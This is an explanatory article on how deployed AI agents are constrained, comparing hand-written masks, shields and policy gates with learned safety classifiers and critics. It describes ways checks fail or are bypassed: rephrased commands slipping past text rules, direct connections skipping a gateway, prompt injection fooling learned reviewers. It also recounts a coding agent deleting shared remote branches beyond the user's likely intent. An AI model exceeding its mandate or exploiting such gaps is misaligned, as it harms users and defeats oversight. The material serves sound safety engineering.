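# Hand-written action masks and learned constraint models for deployed AI agents

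## What are the two kinds of constraint?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in a loop, such as a robot controller, a driving system, or a language model that calls tools like a command line or an email account. Engineers build or train an agent to complete a task, but many designers use a separate component to check whether each action should run before it takes effect. That component can be a hand-written constraint, which is a rule people write to fix which actions may run. A machine may check or compile the rule, but a person decides its content. The component can also be a learned constraint model, which someone has trained on data, or instructed in a prompt, to judge whether an action is acceptable.

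Robotics and control engineers worked on both kinds of constraint before language models could use tools. Their terms "mask", "shield" and "safety filter" are still used, along with "allowlist" and "sandbox" from computer security.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. A robot's loop has the same structure. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, the agent receives an observation at each time step, picks an action, and receives a new observation and a reward.

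A constraint adds one step, so that the loop runs: observe, propose, check, execute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the arrangement as a learned policy that proposes actions and an independent mechanism that authorises them. ("Policy" there means the agent's own way of picking actions. In computer security the same word means a set of written rules, and both senses are common.)

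Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a small example. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code, and it can exist on a developer's computer and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies. Deleting a local branch leaves the one on the server in place, as the tutorial site Baeldung explains, but deleting the one on the server removes it for everyone who shares the repository.

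### The safety function

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the check as a function of the state $s$ and the proposed action $a$:

$$\varphi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the action is verified safe in that state}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a drone, the state might be position and velocity. For the coding agent, it might include the user's request, the contents of the repository and the commands so far, and the action is the exact command. In the setting that Krasowski and colleagues study, the function may return 0 for a safe action but must never return 1 for an unsafe one. That requires a model of the system that covers everything relevant to safety, and most checks on deployed agents have nothing close to such a model. The notation is still useful because it fits both a crude text-matching rule and a large neural network.

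A hand-written action mask might refuse any command that begins with `git push`. It would return 0 (refuse) for `git push origin --delete old-login`, which deletes the branch "old-login" from the server, and 1 (allow) for `git branch -d old-login`, which deletes the local copy. The mask checks only the command's text, so it would return 0 even if the user had explicitly asked to delete the remote branch. It can also miss a push that is written differently. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code uses a similar rule as an example and warns that it does not match the same command written as `git -C . push`.

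A classifier used in place of the mask can be given the user's words along with the command. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have had only local branches in mind. If the user had typed "delete old-login on the server too", the same classifier could return 1 for the same command. The odd spelling should make no difference, since the classifier is instructed to judge a command by its real effect and not its surface. This is only an expectation, because nobody can determine in advance what the classifier will return by inspecting the model.

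### Where a constraint can sit

An action mask works before the agent chooses. It is a list of the actions allowed in the current state, and everything off the list gets probability zero. For an agent with a finite set of actions, Krasowski and colleagues give the masked probabilities as

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\,\text{allowed}}\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of the action without the mask. Suppose the agent would list the branches with probability 0.2, delete a local branch with probability 0.3 and delete a remote one with probability 0.5. The mask removes the remote deletion, and the other two rise to 0.4 and 0.6, in the same proportion as before. Language-model agents have a coarse equivalent. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context, so the model never has it as an option.

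Other constraints let the agent choose freely and step in afterwards. With action replacement, the system swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, such as an emergency stop or a random pick from the safe set. With action projection, it looks for the allowed action closest to what the agent proposed:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

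If a robot arm's proposed speed is 2.0 metres per second and the limit is 1.5, the arm moves at 1.5, the nearest permitted speed. Finding the nearest permitted action requires a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that one may not exist when the actions are discrete. For example, the nearest permitted command to deleting a remote branch might be deleting the local copy, or it might be listing the candidates and asking. A check on a language-model agent can avoid this problem by refusing the call and returning the reason, so that the agent can try something else. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step, which searches for a nearby tool call that the written policy allows and that still serves the user's intent.

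A constraint can also be a sandbox, an environment around the agent that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach. Course slides from UT Austin describe limits that the operating system enforces even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A sandbox doesn't distinguish between branches, so if it cuts off the network, it blocks every other push along with the remote deletion. *AgentTrust* (2026) treats sandboxes as a complement to checks on actions, because they constrain where an action runs. A sandbox also may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits.

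*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) explains that a check's placement determines which actions reach it and what information it receives about them. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers receives the full content of each request, but a network connection that the agent's code opens directly bypasses the gateway, so even a perfect safety function there could not block it. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can catch nearly every action, but it receives only low-level facts about each one, such as a file path, and no record of the tool or the task.

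### Constraints that people write

Besides the mask, three hand-written forms are common. One is the shield, a component that stops or replaces unsafe actions and is usually derived from a formal specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before the agent starts work, using a coarse model of the environment and requirements written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, a requirement might be that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. An algorithm then treats the environment as an opponent in a game and rules out every state from which that opponent could force a violation. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so a check that only detected the fall would come too late. A shield can either give the agent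 a list of safe actions to choose from, which makes it an action mask, or correct the agent's choice afterward. Its guarantees depend on how accurately the model represents the environment.

An allowlist is a fixed list of actions that may run without further review. Claude Code has one for tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files and search text. Actions not on the list go to another check or to a person.

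A policy gate is code that checks each proposed tool call against written rules before the call runs. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a gate that blocks any purchase above 500 dollars and asks the user to confirm one between 100 and 500. A gate can also take the agent's earlier actions into account, for instance by blocking external email just after the agent has processed data from a suspicious source. Sankar and colleagues write their rules in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs.

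### Constraints that models learn

A safety classifier returns allow or block for a proposed action, and its training data matters a good deal. *AgentTrust* draws a contrast with general content moderators such as Llama Guard, which sort text into categories of harmful content. How a moderator classifies a command that wipes a disk will depend on the surrounding text, although the important fact is that the command is irreversible.

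A safety critic outputs a number, which someone then has to turn into a decision. The critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) estimates the probability of a future failure from a given state and action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses a critic that deliberately overestimates danger, and allows an action if the estimate $Q_C(s,a)$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$. This gives a safety function of the usual form, equal to 1 below the threshold and 0 otherwise.

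A safety filter changes an agent's action only when the action is judged unsafe. Engineers can write one by hand or train one. The learned filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) passes an action unchanged if a safety critic accepts it. Otherwise, the filter searches in a fixed number of small steps for the closest action the critic would accept. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over.

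The newest form is the language-model reviewer, a general-purpose model given written instructions to approve or reject each action in place of a human. One example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

### Who draws the boundary

A constraint is hand-written if a specification that people wrote determines whether an action is allowed, and learned if a model judges each case. This differs slightly from the distinction between code and neural networks. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues counts as hand-written even though an algorithm builds it and the result may be an automaton that is hard to read, because it enforces a specification that people wrote. People also wrote the prompt for the reviewer in auto mode, which contains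 more than twenty block rules in plain English. The reviewer still belongs with the learned models, because the model has to decide case by case whether an instruction such as "clean up old branches" covers a particular deletion.

The two kinds of constraint differ in who or what decides whether a given action is acceptable. A practical way to tell them apart is to look at how someone would change which actions are acceptable. Someone can edit a written rule and work out the result, but changing a learned model means retraining it, rewording its prompt or shifting its threshold, and then measuring what changed.

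Many policies combine both kinds of constraint. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that handles email and payments. Any program can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient by adding up the amounts. A ban on emailing personal information to people off an approved list is harder to enforce. A program can easily look up the recipient, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the text contains personal information. Products can also combine both kinds, so it makes more sense to sort their components than the products themselves. Claude Code, for example, applies its allowlist first, lets edits inside the project folder through, and leaves the rest to the classifier.

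### Counting mistakes

Any constraint, written or learned, can block a safe action or allow a dangerous one. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and reviewers later agree that 20 were dangerous.

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Acceptable actions | 931 | 49 | 980 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the constraint lets through, which here is 3 of 20, or 15%. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it stops, which here is 49 of 980, or 5%. The two rates have different denominators. Because dangerous actions are rare, 49 of the 66 blocked actions were acceptable, even with a false-block rate of only 5%.

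The miss rate and the false-block rate mean little separately, because a constraint can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything. Both rates also weight all actions equally, so deleting a stale branch counts as much as deleting the company's customer records.

### Four grounds for comparison

Coverage is the share of important harms that the constraint can recognise. It differs from the miss rate, which depends on the actions in the test. The `git push` rule could have a miss rate of zero on a test of ordinary pushes and still have tiny coverage, because it would not stop the agent from deleting a database.

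Portability is how well a constraint keeps working with a new agent, tool, task, place or policy. If the agent deletes the branch through the hosting company's web interface, the `git push` rule doesn't apply. A classifier might still work, but the new tool may be out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data, and a wrong answer in that case can look just like a right one.

Auditability is how far an outsider can establish what a constraint will do and why it acted. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Someone with the list of rules and a command can work out the outcome by hand, though this gets tedious with enough wildcards. Díaz and colleagues list testability and auditability among the strengths of policy engines. They write that defences that rely on a model's judgement are non-deterministic and can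 fail in unpredictable ways.

Written rules and learned models fail in different ways. A written rule fails in cases its writer did not foresee, or when the right decision depends on context. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The email may be the summary the user wanted or a theft of data, and a simple fixed rule struggles to tell them apart. A learned model can misread the context it has, and take "clean up" as consent to more than the user meant. It can also be open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, to redirect the agent. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its classifier largely for this reason. A gap in a rule is there every time, so an attacker can rely on it and an engineer can reproduce it in order to close it. An input that fools a learned model once may not fool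 it on the next run, which makes the fault harder to exploit and harder to reproduce.

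## How do hand-written masks and shields work, and what do they guarantee?

### Masking inside a neural network

In an agent built on a neural network, a mask acts between the network's output and the choice of an action. The network outputs a score $l_i$ for each action, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i\mid s)=\frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

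To forbid an action, a programmer overwrites its score with a very large negative number before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each score 1.0. Without a mask, each has a probability of 0.25. If the rules forbid the third action, its score becomes −100,000,000 and its exponential is practically zero, so the other three actions each get a probability of one third.

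The mask also affects training. Suppose the agent picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the training update pushes the first score up in proportion to 0.75 and each of the others down in proportion to 0.25. With the mask, the four pushes are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The forbidden action's score receives no push, so the network learns nothing about that action from this step. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is still valid for the masked policy, so standard training methods keep working.

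The experiments tested masking in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. The masked actions were impossible under the game's rules, such as giving an order to an empty square, so a mistake only wasted a turn. A mask would block dangerous actions in the same way. The probability that a random choice of unit is valid falls from 2/16 on a map of 4 by 4 squares to 2/576, or about 0.3%, on a map of 24 by 24.

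The usual alternative to a mask is a penalty, which deducts some reward for every invalid action. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on four map sizes. Agents with a mask reached an average return of 40, which counted as solving the task, on every map. Agents with penalties reached 40 only on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01, and none averaged more than 1 on any larger map. A penalty of 1 produced a score of zero even on the smallest map, apparently because it discouraged the agent from exploring. A follow-up paper, *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021), identifies masking as one of two essential techniques for an agent that plays the whole game. After about 60 hours of training on one machine, their best agent could beat every past competition bot they tried on a single map.

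### Removing the constraint after training

Huang and Ontañón also tested agents trained with the mask after removing it. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where the agent tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. On the three larger maps, these agents still did far better than the ones trained with penalties. But they had not learned the rules the mask enforced, which is expected if the updates carry no information about forbidden actions.

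Shields have the same problem. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if a shield swaps an unsafe action for a safe one and the agent credits the reward to its original choice, the unsafe action can end up in the agent's best policy. Punishing the agent for its original choice helps it learn, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

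Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield on a two-player version of Snake. At each junction, the shield estimated the risk of a collision in every corridor over the next 15 steps. A simple agent trained with the shield won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, and an agent trained without one won 54. In most of their experiments with deep neural networks, shielded training produced final policies that behaved less safely than those from unshielded training. This happened even when agents had received a negative reward for each blocked action.

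### Computing a shield

The rules of a game determine which moves are invalid now, but a shield also has to account for the later consequences of an action, as in the earlier example of the car and the cliff. Alshiekh and colleagues work through the specification, model and resulting shield for a hot-water tank.

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. An agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve has to keep its new setting for three seconds. In temporal logic, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "one second later", so the requirements on the level and on opening the valve are:

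$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level}>0)\wedge\mathbf{G}(\text{level}<100)\wedge\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{open})\rightarrow\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open}\big)$$

A matching requirement covers closing the valve. The model is deliberately crude: it includes the ranges for the flows but leaves out the heater, because heating is irrelevant to these requirements. An algorithm combines the specification and the model into a game with 602 states, in which the controller sets the valve and an opponent picks the flows.

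The next step is to find the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can meet the requirements forever, whatever the opponent does. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard procedure. The algorithm starts with a set that is too large and deletes every state where no action is certain to keep the system inside the set. Each deletion can leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible results lie in the remaining region.

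For the tank, the resulting shield enforces two thresholds that were not written into the specification. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to the limit of 100. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it commits the tank to three seconds of outflow.

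Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would create a risk of violation no matter what the agent did afterwards. Computing the shield took less than a second for the tank and two seconds for a simulated car. However, Krasowski and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, which limits this kind of shield to small problems.

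### Why a safe action always remains

Krasowski and colleagues give a general form of the guarantee, which also covers robots with continuous states. Let $S_s$ be the set of states that meet the specification, and let $A_\varphi(s)$ be the set of actions that pass the check in state $s$. The check may pass an action only if every state $s'$ that could follow is safe and offers at least one action that passes in turn:

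$$\varphi(s,a)=1\;\Rightarrow\; s'\in S_s\ \text{ and }\ A_\varphi(s')\neq\emptyset\quad\text{for every possible }s'$$

The rest is a proof by induction. The agent starts in a state with at least one passing action. If it takes such an action, the next state is safe and also has a passing action. The same holds at every later step, so the agent never enters an unsafe state and never runs out of allowed actions.

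This definition looks circular because checking one action requires checking the actions that follow it. Designers commonly avoid this in two ways. They can compute in advance a set of states that the system can stay inside, like the tank's winning region, and test whether the action keeps the system there. Or they can predict the system's motion for a limited time and require it to end in a set of states where a backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.

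The argument depends on the model covering everything relevant to safety, though the model can be much simpler than reality as long as it errs towards including too many outcomes. The agent's observations also have to be correct within known noise bounds, so a robot's perception needs verification too. Every action has to go through the check, and the agent has to start in a state from which safety can be maintained. Designers also often define "safe" so that it doesn't cover unavoidable harm caused by others, since no controller can prevent every collision that another driver is determined to cause.

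A rule such as the `git push` mask has none of this. It blocks one form of command, but nobody has shown what the commands it allows can lead to.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Once a check exists, designers still have to decide what happens to an unsafe proposal. With replacement, the system executes

$$a^{\varphi}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

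where $\psi(s)$ is a random draw from the safe actions or the output of a backup controller. Projection instead searches for the safe action closest to the proposal, using the formula given earlier. To make that search practical, engineers often use a control barrier function, which converts a limit on states into a limit on actions. Finding such a function is hard, especially around moving obstacles.

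Masking with a finite list of actions uses the renormalised probabilities $\pi_m(a\mid s)$ described earlier. For continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method and proposed one that squeezes the whole range of actions into the safe range:

$$\tilde a=(a-a_{\min})\,\frac{a^{\varphi}_{\max}-a^{\varphi}_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}+a^{\varphi}_{\min}$$

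The formula requires the two ranges to have the same centre. Suppose actions run from −2 to 2 and only those from −1 to 1 are safe.

| | Agent proposes 1.6 (unsafe) | Agent proposes 0.5 (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | a random value from −1 to 1, or the backup action | 0.5 |
| Projection | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Rescaling changes safe proposed actions as well as unsafe ones. Projection moves every unsafe proposed action to the edge of the safe set, which can leave the agent few safe actions at the next step.

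Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning set-ups (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with discrete and with continuous actions) and ran each with ten random seeds. All three methods prevented every safety violation, as the theory predicts, while unprotected agents kept violating the limits even after their training had settled. The methods differed more clearly on the drone task, where replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required fewer interventions than projection.

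They then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the check had to change an action. With both replacement and projection, this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and the agents outperformed the average of the unprotected ones. Penalties had failed in μRTS, where they were used instead of a mask and agents on large maps rarely found a valid action to learn from. Here the check always supplied a safe action, and the penalty only added information.

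The ranking is weak evidence about the three methods in general. Both tasks are small stabilisation problems, and the rescaling formula suits only some shapes of safe set. The formula did well on the pendulum and gave mixed results on the drone. Krasowski and colleagues describe masking as easy to implement and effective when the actions are discrete. Projection worked less well for them because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. They recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a suitable barrier function or planner.

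### Specifications that change during a run

The early shields enforced one specification, fixed in advance. A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, so its specification changes. There are too many possible arrangements of obstacles to compute a separate shield for each. In Corsi and colleagues' experiments, even the coarsest grid divided the robot's surroundings into 400 cells, which would have required $2^{400}$ shields. Recomputing the shield from scratch at each step avoids this but is slow.

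Corsi and colleagues instead compute a small shield for each cell in advance, which keeps the robot out of that cell. When the robot detects obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that the shields for all the occupied cells allow. This can leave some states without any allowed action, even though each shield offered one. A second step removes those states and any others that could lead to them. Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing it. The simulated robot moved in steps of a tenth of a second, so an update that takes seconds would be too slow in real time.

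A robot can also pass from the area one shield covers into a position where the next shield has no safe action. To prevent this, Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle, and they keep the old shield running until a new one covers the robot's current position. They prove this is safe if the obstacles stand still, so the proof doesn't cover a person walking into the robot's path. In the simulations the robot sometimes got stuck, which they describe as a known problem with shields.

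### Specifications that allow some risk

In many tasks, every useful action carries some risk. A delivery drone, for example, might be allowed a 5% chance of a crash. A classical shield handles such tasks badly because it permits only the actions that minimize risk.

An older remedy was to compare each action's risk with that of the safest action available. The Snake shield of Könighofer and colleagues could allow an action $a$ if $\delta\cdot\text{risk}(a)$ did not exceed this minimum risk. With $\delta=0.5$, an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this type of shield does not guarantee a limit on the total risk, because permitted risks accumulate over a run. In one of its examples, an agent that takes a 10% risk at each of three steps fails with a probability of 27.1%. If the safest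 action has zero risk, the shield allows only zero-risk actions, so it becomes as strict as a classical one.

They also prove that a shield for probabilistic safety can't both guarantee the permitted limit on risk and leave alone every agent that already meets it. Classical shields can do both when the permitted risk is zero. Suppose that chance sends an agent to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, that each room has one safe action and one fatal action, and that the specification permits a 50% risk of failure. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the specification, but an agent that would take it in both fails every time. When an agent in room 1 proposes the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, it can't guarantee the limit. If it blocks the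 action in either room, it interferes with an agent that met the specification.

Heck and colleagues give up some permissiveness to keep the guarantee. Their method starts with a classical shield and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds a choice to the permitted set only if even the worst agent the new shield allows would stay within the limit. An online version starts without a log and updates the shield between runs, because updating it during a run would break the guarantee.

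In one of the drone tasks, a reward-seeking agent had a 24% chance of crashing without a shield, against a limit of 20%. The classical shield cut the risk to zero but allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. A shield of the older relative type, which uses a fixed margin instead of a ratio, allowed every action and left the risk at 24%. The new shield built from a log allowed 66% of the actions and kept the risk at exactly 20%. The advantage varied widely, and in some other tests the new shields were no more permissive than the classical one. They also require complete knowledge of the environment's probabilities, which is hard to get outside a simulation.

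### How masks and shields fail

A proof covers only the rules in the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in the Atari game Seaquest with two rules about when a submarine must or must not surface. The agent never broke either rule, but the rules didn't cover the hostile objects that the submarine must also avoid or destroy. Huang and Ontañón deliberately limited their mask to which units the agent could command or attack, so the agent could still issue orders that were invalid in other ways. Krasowski and colleagues found that most published work uses simple specifications, such as staying stable or avoiding an area, while real traffic rules are more complex.

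A wrong model is harder to notice. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. If the tank's inlet delivered 3 litres per second, the shield could let the tank overflow. Once the shield had registered the mismatch, it would allow every action from then on, because the construction would count the game as already won. One remedy that Krasowski and colleagues describe is a separate monitor that compares the system's recent behaviour with the model.

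Designers can guard against modelling errors by assuming a wider range of outcomes, but the shield then blocks more safe actions. At the extreme, an automated car would never leave the side of the road. Computing limits can also cause a shield to block safe actions. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a precise method for finding safe states, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables, and coarser methods can discard safe states along with unsafe ones.

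Finally, an agent can reach a state in which the constraint allows no action. The induction argument excludes this, but rules that people write one at a time come with no such argument, and together they can forbid every action even if each rule is reasonable. Shields that check only a fixed number of steps ahead have a related weakness, because they can let the agent enter a situation whose dangers lie beyond those steps. Könighofer and colleagues avoid a standstill by always permitting the safest available action, even if it is likely to end in a collision.

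## How do models learn which actions to block, and what can be promised about them?

Masks and shields require someone to specify the danger in advance. For many harms, nobody can write that specification, so engineers train a model on examples instead. The harms the model can detect depend on where the examples came from.

### Sources of training data

A model can learn which actions to block most directly from examples labeled safe or unsafe. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on such labels for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. The model receives the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and returns a risk score from 0 to 1. Because unsafe actions are rare, the training gives them extra weight. Without the proposed action as an input, the model couldn't distinguish a harmless tap on "Cancel" from a tap on "Confirm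 Transfer" on the same screen.

Models can also learn from observed failures. A team runs a system, usually in a simulator, and records which actions came before failures. Safety critics such as the one in *Learning to be Safe* use records like these. They can learn about dangers that no annotator thought of, but only after those dangers have caused failures.

Demonstrations give less direct evidence. If experienced forklift drivers always go around one corner of a warehouse, even though cutting across would be quicker, a model can infer that something rules out the shorter route. Researchers call this inverse constraint learning. The inference is uncertain because the drivers may have had another errand on the way.

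Designers can also define failure by its result, such as a crash or an overspent budget, and train a model to predict whether an action will lead to that result many steps later. Labels on single actions can miss these delayed failures.

### The safety layer of 2018

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted an agent to respect physical limits even while it was still learning. Their examples included robots and the cooling systems of data centres. In their method, people choose a measurable quantity, called a safety signal, and set its limit $C_i$. A model learns how actions change the signal:

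$$\bar c_i(s')\approx \bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top a$$

Here $\bar c_i(s)$ is the signal now, $\bar c_i(s')$ is the signal one step later, and $a$ lists the control settings. A small neural network outputs $g_i(s)$, which estimates how much each control moves the signal in the current state. The network learns by minimising its squared prediction error on logged steps.

The safety layer then projects the agent's proposal onto the nearest action that the model predicts will stay within the limit. Projection usually requires a numerical search, but here the prediction is linear in the action. If at most one limit matters at a time, the answer takes a few lines of arithmetic:

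$$\lambda_i=\left[\frac{g_i^\top a+\bar c_i(s)-C_i}{g_i^\top g_i}\right]^+,\qquad \tilde a=a-\lambda_{i^*}\,g_{i^*}$$

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. The symbol $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ turns negative values into zero, so a safe proposal passes unchanged. The index $i^*$ is the limit with the largest $\lambda_i$.

Suppose a server room is at 26 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and the agent wants to turn two fans down by 2 units each. The network estimates that each unit of reduction adds 0.3 °C for the first fan and 0.4 °C for the second, so the room would reach 27.4 °C. Then $\lambda=0.4/0.25=1.6$, and the layer turns the fans down by 1.52 and 1.36 units instead. The predicted temperature is then exactly 27 °C, and the fan with the stronger effect gets the larger correction.

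Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, which involved keeping a ball inside a region or steering a spaceship between walls. With the layer, agents never broke a limit in any of ten training runs per task. Agents that were only penalized for approaching the walls often broke the limits, whatever margin the researchers tried.

This result is experimental, not a proof, because the linear prediction can be wrong. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, unlike the shield for the water tank. It worked because the systems respond quickly and the researchers set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries, which left room to brake. Training on episodes that each repeated a single random action made the network more accurate but the safety layer worse, apparently because those episodes involved less exploration.

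Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* describes a system that still used written limits in real data centres. The agent discards low-confidence actions, and a second check compares its chosen actions with the operators' list of constraints.

### Training on consequences

Many guardrails for language models learn from a proxy for harm, such as the wording of an output or another model's opinion of it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained one on outcomes instead. They define a margin $\ell(s)$, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, and which is negative once the agent has failed. The guardrail learns to approximate

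$$V=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

This is the smallest margin the agent would reach if it followed the best possible policy $\pi$ from now on. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. The states with $V\ge 0$ correspond to a shield's winning region, except that a model estimates them from text descriptions of the situation. The guardrail, ReGuard, is a Llama model with one billion parameters. It estimates the same quantity for each proposed action and substitutes its own action when the estimate is zero or below.

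In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove the whole way, compared with 85.2% for a controller with full knowledge of the scene. A policy trained on a language model's evaluations of each action succeeded in 44.4% of runs. The best prompted general-purpose model, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%, though much stronger models have appeared since.

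The timing of interventions mattered as much as the steering. Pandya and colleagues also trained a policy on labels from the full-knowledge controller, and it succeeded 81.9% of the time, slightly better than ReGuard. They then used this policy as the fallback for a monitor that had learned to predict only whether the next step would cause a crash. The combination barely improved on the unprotected agents, because the monitor intervened when it was already too late to steer away. A version of the monitor that simply stopped the car had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended at that point, whereas a real car at speed can't stop instantly.

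The other two tests are weaker evidence. In the shopping task, the guardrail had to keep a cart under 50 dollars with a limited number of removals. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but GPT-4o did equally well without any special training. In the driver-assistance task, ReGuard wrote advice for a simulated driver, played by another language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who listened only to urgent advice. ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so this task tested only whether it could persuade the driver.

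ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. In the driving task, it detected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not save the car. The method needs a simulator that reports reliable outcomes, which many tasks for language-model agents lack. It also learns one fixed definition of failure.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the score at which a learned model blocks catches more dangerous actions but also stops more acceptable ones. How good this trade can get depends on what the model observes. Suppose a check receives only the type of each command:

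| Type of command | Share of dangerous actions | Share of acceptable actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes shared data | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Changes shared data | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Anything else | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

Blocking only deletions gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 1%. Blocking changes as well gives 10% for both. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best rule blocks actions in order of their likelihood ratio, which is how much more common they are among unacceptable actions than acceptable ones, with a random choice at the boundary if necessary. For a miss rate of 25%, the check should block every deletion and a random half of the changes, which stops 5.5% of acceptable actions. No rule or combination of models using the same information can have a lower false-block rate at that miss rate. Ray applies the lemma to agent guardrails.

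More information can improve the trade-off if the model uses it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and instructions. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output, so a check that reads only the action can do no better than chance. A 7-billion-parameter judge model ranked the unauthorised case as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter model scored at chance.

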